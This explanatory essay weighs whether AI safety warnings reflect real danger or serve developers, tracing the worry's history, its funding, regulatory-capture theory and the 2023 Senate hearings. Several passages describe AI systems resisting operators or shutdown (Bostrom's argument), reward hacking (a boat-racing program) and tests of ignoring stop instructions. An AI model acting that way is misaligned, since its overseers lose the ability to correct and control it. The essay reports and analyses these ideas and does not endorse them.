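# Is AI safety a substantive concern or an industry narrative? Warnings about frontier models and their effect on government policy

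## What the two claims say and what would tell them apart

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The public uses them through products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The heads of some of these companies have said that their technology could contribute to mass deaths and, in the extreme case, to human extinction. Many researchers outside the companies agree. Critics reply that the warnings serve the interests of the companies that issue them.

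Governments have to decide whom to believe. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described US AI legislation as largely stalled at the end of November 2026. The article also reported that Democrats were due to take over both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders were calling for a bill. Stanton lists fears ranging from extinction and cyberattacks to mass unemployment.

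The dispute about motives mostly concerns the severe end of that range. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do serious harm, for instance with pathogens or cyberattacks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Either could become a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large harm such as mass deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as dangers, and argues that the size of each depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models.

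Testing matters because developers don't program a frontier model's abilities individually. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well, and the developer learns much of what it can do only afterwards. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In a cyber evaluation, testers might ask the model to break into a deliberately vulnerable network and record how far it gets. Biology evaluations often measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as web search. To measure it, testers can split volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model and compare the results. Other evaluations test how a model behaves, such as whether it ignores an instruction to stop.

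Developers usually report such results in a system card, a document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Many also have a safety framework, a written policy on which abilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. The company that writes these documents also sells the model, so tests by outsiders are especially important evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run some of these tests.

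### The two claims at their strongest

The substantive-concern claim is that technical findings support the worry about severe AI risk, whoever voices it. In its strongest form, the claim rests on tests that outsiders can repeat and on the judgement of people with nothing to sell, so accepting it doesn't require trusting any company. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on people's judgement. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics by its account, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. It adds that several company heads voiced the same fear before they had companies, and that some employees quit to raise the alarm and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares.

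That is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of danger, because a survey records opinions, and people in one field can share the same mistakes. The claim of danger therefore depends on the test results. The blog also separates insiders from outsiders a little too neatly. It counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind today's models, as unaffiliated with any major AI company, although he worked at Google until 2023.

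The industry-narrative claim is that worry about AI risk spreads, or grows out of proportion, because it serves developers. Astral Codex Ten, which rejects the claim, sorts it into three versions. The first is that the warnings are hype, because they imply that an AI clever enough to kill everyone is also clever enough for office work. The second is that they are a distraction, because coverage of extinction displaces coverage of problems such as plagiarism and water use. The third, which the blog considers the most popular, is that they help developers achieve regulatory capture, because fear of AI leads governments to trust only a few big, well-connected firms with it.

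None of these versions requires anyone to lie, because executives can believe what they say while investors, journalists and officials reward the fears that suit the companies and neglect the rest. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), noted that the two companies were raising their alarms just before planned share sales and the US midterm elections. In it, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside present dangers, such as military systems that already kill people. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, makes a similar point, arguing that a few corporations dominate the technology and that their position shapes what the public and policymakers understand by AI safety.

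Those who deny the danger have interests too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Disqualifying everyone with a stake in the outcome would leave few speakers on either side.

### Four questions instead of one

The dispute becomes easier to handle once it is four questions:

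- Where did the worry come from?
- Does evidence support it?
- Who gains from it?
- Did it change policy?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others mostly open. A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn the public can still misjudge how hard it is to grow a pathogen. A company can profit from fear of a real danger, as makers of smoke alarms do. A worry can also be sincere, well supported and profitable, and still have no effect on any law.

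Some of the sharper commentary of late 2026 already separates the questions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected that a company then winning the race and preparing to sell shares should not set the pace for everyone. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for seeing no need for regulation, but also asked readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

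*The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), an open letter published on the eve of Anthropic's share sale, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Its signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of human extinction from AI for many years, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Both men think Anthropic gains from this branding, though they agree on very little else.

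### What counts as regulatory capture

The idea of regulatory capture bears on both of the last two questions, on gain and on policy. It goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. That article made the idea famous, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

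Stigler asked why a powerful industry would seek rules from the state when it could seek cash. He reasoned that cash attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the gain with existing firms. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He pointed to the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. According to ProMarket's (2021) account of the theory, voters put up with such arrangements because a small group of producers can organise and lobby, while millions of consumers each lose little, know little about the matter and do not organise.

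One of Stigler's own examples shows why a motive does not settle whether a claim is true. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, partly under the influence of railroads, which were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler tried to predict each state's limit from the number of trucks on farms, the average length of railroad hauls (trucks threatened short hauls most) and the share of highways with a good surface. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors explained about half of the variation between states. Limits were looser where railroads had less to fear from trucks, and also where the roads could bear the load. (For six-wheel trucks the fit was much poorer, and the effect of road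 quality was too uncertain to rely on.) Heavy trucks could damage weak roads even though the railroads wanted the limits for selfish reasons.

Later economists softened the theory. A fifty-year reassessment on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives its most famous line as the main example. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays an observation by Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's work, that rules that do good on balance for health or safety can still favour large firms. For example, proving to the US drug regulator that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear the cost far more easily than a small one.

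So does a rule count as captured whenever industry helped to shape it? On one reading, yes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who described capture broadly as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), ask for more. In their definition capture needs a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, and that outcome must result from industry influence on policymakers. Influence alone is not enough, because officials often need technical knowledge that only companies have. A bad law that industry had no part in does not qualify either. Most people who talk about capture in AI, they observe, have in mind Stigler's picture of big firms welcoming strict rules, but their own definition also covers companies that lobby to weaken rules or to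 prevent them. (Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured.)

This definition is the more useful one here, but it requires critics who call a safety rule captured to show that it harms the public. Whether it does depends largely on whether the danger is real. A licensing scheme that shuts out small firms is wasteful if the models are harmless, but may be justified if they could help someone start an epidemic. Critics who allege capture therefore still have to answer the question about evidence.

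### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory explains why firms want rules, but it explains less well why the public supports them with moral enthusiasm. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, addressed that question in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they objected to drink. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Both groups gained, and neither had to deceive the other.

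Yandle returned to the theory sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), adding that the side that profits from a rule cares more about its details than its principle. Bootleggers would support a ban on legal Sunday sales of alcohol, but never a ban on Sunday drinking. He listed clues to look for, such as exemptions for existing firms and stricter standards for newcomers. He also described how logging restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl put more than five million acres of federal forest out of reach. Lumber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year before. The company's profit has no bearing on whether the owl was in danger.

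The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI. It casts safety campaigners as the Baptists, calling many of them "undoubtedly sincere", and the leading developers as the bootleggers, who have a motive because competition is fierce and prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. It concludes that private standards and insurance may govern AI better than legislation. The institute makes its case "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks", but if the risks are large, a rule that also enriches incumbents could still be the right one. Yandle's advice to read the details is more useful. A licence that every model maker must buy would fit his pattern, while a duty that applies only above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that only the largest developers reach, would fit it badly.

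### How much a warning is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a self-interested warning can and cannot do. Suppose a legislator thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real, and a developer then warns her about it. The developer would give that warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not, since warning is good for business either way.

Picture 100 such dangers, 20 real and 80 imaginary. The developer warns about 18 of the real ones and 64 of the imaginary ones, which makes 82 warnings, of which 18 are right:

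P(real | warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

The legislator has moved from 20% to 22%, which is hardly worth the meeting. Now suppose that she ignores the developer and commissions an outside test, which comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. It flags 16 of the 20 real dangers and 16 of the 80 imaginary ones:

P(real | positive test) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

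How much each piece of evidence should change the legislator's estimate depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. For the warning it is 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125, and for the test it is 4. Critics are right that a warning a company would give anyway is poor evidence. But they would be wrong to treat it as evidence of safety, because it still raises the legislator's estimate slightly. A negative outside test would lower the estimate from 20% to about 6%.

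The same calculation applies to system cards. If a developer could choose and present its tests so that an alarming result appeared with probability 0.6 even where no danger existed, a positive result would raise the 20% estimate only to 25%. A company that wants to ship a product may instead test gently, which would make a reassuring system card weak evidence. Actions that cost a company money can be stronger evidence than its statements. Suppose it would hold back a profitable model with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. Holding the model back would then raise the estimate from 20% to about 56%, although 0.1 may be too low, since companies also delay products for ordinary commercial reasons.

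The two claims lead to different expectations about the record. Lobbying is the hardest part to interpret, because versions of the industry-narrative claim predict opposite behavior. A developer seeking regulatory capture should want strict rules that its rivals cannot meet, while one using distant dangers as a distraction should resist any rule that binds it now. Developers' proposals can be compared with what outside campaigners demand. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that when Amodei proposed legislation in November 2026, safety experts outside the company objected that it would not stop the most dangerous advances.

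| | If the concern is substantive | If it is an industry narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | They worry about as much as company insiders do, and can point to findings | Worry clusters among people whom developers employ or fund |
| Outside tests | Testers whom developers do not control find dangerous abilities or conduct, and others can repeat the results | Testers find much less than developers' warnings suggest |
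| Lobbying | No firm prediction for companies, though sincere ones should accept binding rules that cost them money; independent campaigners press for strict rules whether or not developers like them | Developers back rules that hurt smaller rivals (capture), or warn in public and fight binding rules in private (hype and distraction) |

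## Before 2023: the worry precedes the companies

The fear that machines could escape human control is decades older than the companies that now voice it. In a 1960 essay, which Tech Policy Press quotes in *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominating people as they grew more capable. Five years later I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. The better machine could then design one better still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first machine to surpass people would be the last invention they needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

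Although Good saw danger in the machine, he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. The people who later founded AI companies out of fear of AI saw a similar combination of danger and promise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to bring superhuman AI about sooner. Within a few years he had concluded that such a system would be lethal unless someone first worked out how to give it safe goals. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the case to a wide audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a very intelligent system can pursue any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and a system can reach almost none of them once it is switched off. Even without malice,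 a capable system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist its operators.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who rejects the fear, replies that machines will not want to preserve themselves unless people program them to. But in Bostrom's argument, survival is a means to whatever goal a machine has, so nobody would have to program in a desire for it. The argument depends on real systems pursuing goals persistently and competently enough for its logic to apply, and in 2014 nobody could test that on a system of any generality.

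In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, philosophers and entrepreneurs. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, attended and later that month pledged $10 million for safety research. By July the institute had awarded about $7 million, part of it from another funder, to 37 projects, many at universities.

### What the founders said before they had companies

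Three men who later ran AI companies had voiced fears about AI by early 2015. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, collected their statements in his October 2026 essay, which denies any corporate plot. The earliest is from Dario Amodei, then a biology researcher at Stanford, who took part in a strategy discussion about superhuman AI with Yudkowsky and others on October 27, 2013. The record of that discussion is 62 pages long.

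Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He called AI humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, so Alexander is slightly too generous in writing that Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time. Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return.

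Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, when he published two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015. The first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book. Altman thought a machine was more likely to destroy people through indifference than through malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. The second post asked for regulation. Alexander dates both posts to February, but Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) places the second in the first week of March. As the headline suggests, the worry was already fashionable, and Musk and Bill Gates had both spoken about it shortly before.

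Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked for a new US agency and for similar rules in every other country. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Past a certain point in development, the law could require computers with no network connection, code reviews by outsiders, and human approval for each round of self-improvement. Altman doubted that these measures would stop anything except accidental errors.

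Yandle looks for the details that favour someone, and Altman's proposal contains a few. Altman wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", with generous funding for groups that complied. Nine months later he co-founded a group that could have considered itself one of the good guys. But he also proposed inspections and outside code reviews for the business he was about to enter, which a man planning to profit from these rules would hardly have done.

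The post ends by thanking several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". It also thanks Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute. Both had taken part with Amodei in the discussion of October 2013. Because the same small circle read and edited Altman's and Amodei's early thoughts on the subject, Alexander's evidence about one man is not independent of his evidence about the other.

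Altman wrote that superhuman machines were probably decades away. The closest he came to offering evidence was an observation from his student days in Stanford's AI lab, where he learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. Researchers soon made that point more precise. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical research agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The same year, OpenAI published an example from a boat-racing video game. Its program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over while crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

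The boat shows that the mechanism is real, but a program that cheats at a video game is far from one that endangers people, and officials treated it that way. In October 2016 a White House report on AI concluded that concern about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. The US government did not create the agency Altman wanted. The British government went a little further in its 2021 national AI strategy, which promised to take the long-term risk of AI with misaligned goals seriously, but it passed no law on the subject.

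### How the worry helped to found the companies

Fear of AI contributed much more to the founding of AI companies than to regulation. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and in 2011 named AI as his number one risk for the century. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Thiel, who also gave money to the institute, became one of DeepMind's first backers. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded of the danger, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

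That purchase alarmed Musk and Altman. In a May 2015 email, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. That December, they and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit. Yudkowsky spent much of the next several years arguing that nobody was ready to build advanced AI. In 2023 Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funded and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

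Anthropic came out of a quarrel inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, said on a podcast that the safety team was himself and one colleague, with a third on the way. He also wondered how to get rival developers to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested a coalition of developers that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. According to Hedley's account in the New Yorker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

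Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. He later said they shared two beliefs, that large language models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that the models needed strong safeguards. The first belief is a reason to be afraid and also the reason to invest in an AI company. An investor who doubted it would have had little reason to buy shares in Anthropic or to worry about its products.

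*What just happened?*, an essay from inside the AI safety community, says that members rarely criticised the leading companies until recently, and lists Scott Alexander among the few exceptions. His *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) attacked OpenAI's founding plan within days of its announcement. Sam Altman had argued that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Alexander answered that both sides of this debate assumed someone would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as though it were a microwave. By 2023, a commenter on Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI’s latest post* complained that the frontrunners in the feared race were all AI safety companies and that the community had created the race itself.

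### Who paid for the field

Most of the early money came from a few rich people. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which Karnofsky led. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It granted about $5.5 million to a new centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016 and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises policymakers. In 2017 it pledged $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its notice of the grant that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters.

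After that, charity and investment were hard to keep apart, because some of the people who feared AI also owned part of a company that built it. An account of who gained from the worry before 2023 could start with them. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round in 2022, and $500 million of the $580 million raised came from his companies. He was also committing large sums to AI safety and related causes through a charity, the FTX Future Fund, until FTX collapsed that November and it emerged that he had misused customers' money. FTX's bankruptcy administrators later sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion.

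In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions to understand how this network sustained itself. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its central ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations. The paper opens with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, takes a job building language models to reduce the danger, and finds that the same community is increasingly shaping how policymakers think. Members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community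 is heard wherever people discuss AI.

The study did not set out to test the community's beliefs, and none of this makes them false, since physicists have clubs, jargon and prizes too. The community's closeness is still a problem, because its members check each other's work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites the study as showing that members relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked all thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly complains that researchers who developed their ideas outside the universities escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. The field was also very small. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) called it nascent and noted that it had no independent conference.

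*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes a harsher charge from the editors of the journal issue that carried the study. They wrote that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appeared to limit what mainstream computer science could publish. Philanthropic money certainly determined which questions about AI had full-time researchers. That is a more modest influence than inventing a fear, but it probably mattered when governments looked for experts.

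### GPT-2, the model that was too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of passable prose. Amodei was one of the scientists behind it. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Newspapers wrote about an AI too dangerous to release. Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing others from reproducing its work.

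OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and watched for abuse. In August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing, with little apparent effect. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-sized version already public, so the final delay had kept back very little. Dean Ball recalls in *2023* that GPT-2 failed when he tried it on some basic classification tasks in policy research.

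The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but has been more accurate about language models in general. By 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than a thousand unreliable sites full of machine-written articles. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that covert influence operations linked to Russia, China and Iran had used its models, though none seemed to have reached much of an audience. Mass-produced text arrived a few years later than forecast, and there is less sign so far of mass deception.

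The accusation of publicity-seeking is harder to settle. OpenAI was still a non-profit with no product to sell, so withholding the model cost it little money and is weak evidence of sincerity. It also had much to gain from attention, since it set up a profit-making arm the following month and took a billion dollars from Microsoft in July. But people inside OpenAI seem to have meant what they said. Alexander portrays Amodei as almost paranoid in those years, a man who kept saying that what they were building was too risky to publish.

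When OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and charged customers for access. It said that the income would pay for research, that few others could run so large a model, and that it could cut off people who misused it. All three reasons were plausible. OpenAI now had both safety and commercial reasons to restrict access, so the question of motive seems almost irrelevant.

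### How far the early record clears the companies

Alexander is right that the worry came first. Someone who described a fear on a blog in 2015 cannot have invented it in 2023 to sell a chatbot, so versions of the industry-narrative claim that depend on such an invention are wrong.

Most of the better critics' arguments don't require the warnings to be new or insincere. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, again grants that the insiders are sincere, but sees no reason why anyone else should believe them. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, alleges regulatory capture "regardless of Amodei’s specific motivations". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, says that warnings of extinction can double as advertising. That applies to old, honest warnings as much as to new ones.

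People can also use a sincere belief selectively. Yudkowsky argued that superhuman AI would probably be fatal and that nobody should build it until they knew how to make it safe. OpenAI's founders kept most of the first claim but replaced the second with a plan to build it before Google did. Altman's early posts show where he got the fear, but they can't show why his company mentions it in one setting and leaves it out in another. That depends on what the company asks of lawmakers, and the lobbying record from 2024 and 2025 is a better guide to that.

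Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that Silicon Valley promoted a myth of brilliant men and technologies beyond ordinary comprehension so successfully that the men came to believe it themselves. But Amodei and Altman held their beliefs before they founded their companies. The argument may fit some of the thousands of employees who joined later, whose colleagues, salaries and shares all gave them reasons to see their work as momentous.

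There is a simpler explanation for why people who worried about AI early on lead OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the people who worried about AI in 2013, some concluded that nobody should build it and others that they had better build it themselves, and only the second group ended up with AI companies. We would expect this outcome if their fear was sincere, and also if investors rewarded the version of it that justified building. Once founders' fortunes depend on that version, they have less reason to ask whether it was right.

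The history also weakens another of Alexander's arguments, that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. Many people in both groups read the same book, used the same forums and took grants from the same funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are harder to dismiss on this ground, because they had made their names in AI research long before the safety community existed and began raising the alarm in 2023, after seeing what the new models could do.

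## 2023: the warnings reach governments and the critics answer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on March 14, 2023. In an open letter later that month, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. The signatories included Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. No large developer paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

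Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on May 1. He told the New York Times that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying how his words affected the company. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so. One reason he gave was that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and pass it to all the others at once, which human brains can't do. This is a serious argument about how fast such systems could improve, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

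On May 16 Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capabilities. Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities he had in mind. Altman offered to reply in writing, but when Ossoff pressed him he named the ability to influence people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. These examples imply very different laws, because almost any chatbot can influence someone's beliefs, while few if any models of 2023 could have helped much with a new pathogen. Altman added that new rules should not stop small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who also testified, disagreed with his approach and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

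Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an academic then at Cambridge, came up with the idea. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed, as did Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and more than a hundred professors of AI. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. The center said people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to make this easier.

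The company heads had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause in their work, but they did sign a statement that committed them to nothing. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how much they would give up. The professors' signatures are more informative, because most of the professors had no model to sell and some risked looking foolish to colleagues.

Politicians responded quickly to the statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a speech. By the end of the year the United States had issued an executive order on AI and Britain had hosted a summit. The letter calling for a pause had much less effect. Bengio and Russell, who had signed it, testified to the Senate subcommittee on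 July 25 alongside Amodei, who warned about biological weapons. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, told them he didn't think a pause would happen, because AI was in a gold rush.

### What the senators heard

The subcommittee held six "Oversight of AI" hearings between May 2023 and September 2024. Leach (2026) analysed all of them in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, covering about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She asked which understandings of AI the industry put forward and the senators then adopted. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, marked passages that were mostly about three lines long, and grouped these into themes.

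The three she found were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values, which China would not do. She shows that the senators sometimes repeated these claims without the industry's qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't do so. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses".

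Danger is not one of the three themes, which doesn't fit well with the view that the companies won Congress over by frightening it. On Leach's account, they did so mostly with promises. But she was looking for ideas that rested on familiar visions of progress or on an industry view of the public interest, so danger was less likely to form a theme of its own. She also gives no counts. Danger did come up, as when Altman said that his worst fear was to "cause significant harm to the world", and Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

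The most useful part of her study explains why such fears led to so little. People assumed AI was coming anyway, so they did not see slowing it down as an option, however frightening it was. Altman gave the senators a choice between a company that releases its systems gradually, so that society can adjust, and one that builds something very powerful in secret and releases it all at once. He did not mention the option of not building it. He had also assumed that AI was coming anyway in his 2015 email to Musk.

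Leach overstates the industry's share of the witnesses. She writes that ten of the sixteen participants represented the industry, but her appendix lists 21 participants and labels only eight of them simply as tech industry. The count reaches ten if it includes Bengio and Gary Marcus, two professors whom she classes as both academic and industrial, and Marcus is a persistent critic of the companies' claims. Three of the eight ran small firms and came to discuss election deepfakes. Large promises also came from outside the industry. Russell gave the largest figure in the hearings, valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, four months after the publication of the letter he had signed calling for a pause in its development.

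### The critics answer

The critics made four separate arguments in 2023, often more than one in the same article. The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, published the week of the extinction statement, contains three of them.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that warnings about a product's dangers also advertise its power. Saying that a product could end humanity "makes the product seem more powerful", she said, and investors want powerful products. But such warnings can also hurt a company, because customers may not want a product that frightens them and governments may restrict it. Other industries have usually judged that this harm outweighs the benefit. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that nuclear power companies always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as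 a sign of how new the AI companies' trick is, though it could equally be a sign that some of their executives believe what they say.

Bender's argument is strongest if AI systems lack the power claimed for them. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told The Atlantic that GPT-4 was only "more data and parameters", without a fundamental change in how such systems work. She was largely right about the method, but this proved a poor reason to expect little from later models, since developers later got much more out of the same basic approach.

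Whittaker's main complaint was that people were using the extinction story, which she called a ghost story, "to hijack attention" from the problems regulation should solve. Deborah Raji, who studies bias in algorithms, said it drew attention away from problems people could start working on immediately. Facial recognition systems were misidentifying black people, recruiting software was favouring men, and fraudsters were using synthetic voices and pictures. Raji added that these harms fall mostly on people the powerful find easy to ignore, whereas the end of civilisation would also harm the rich. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

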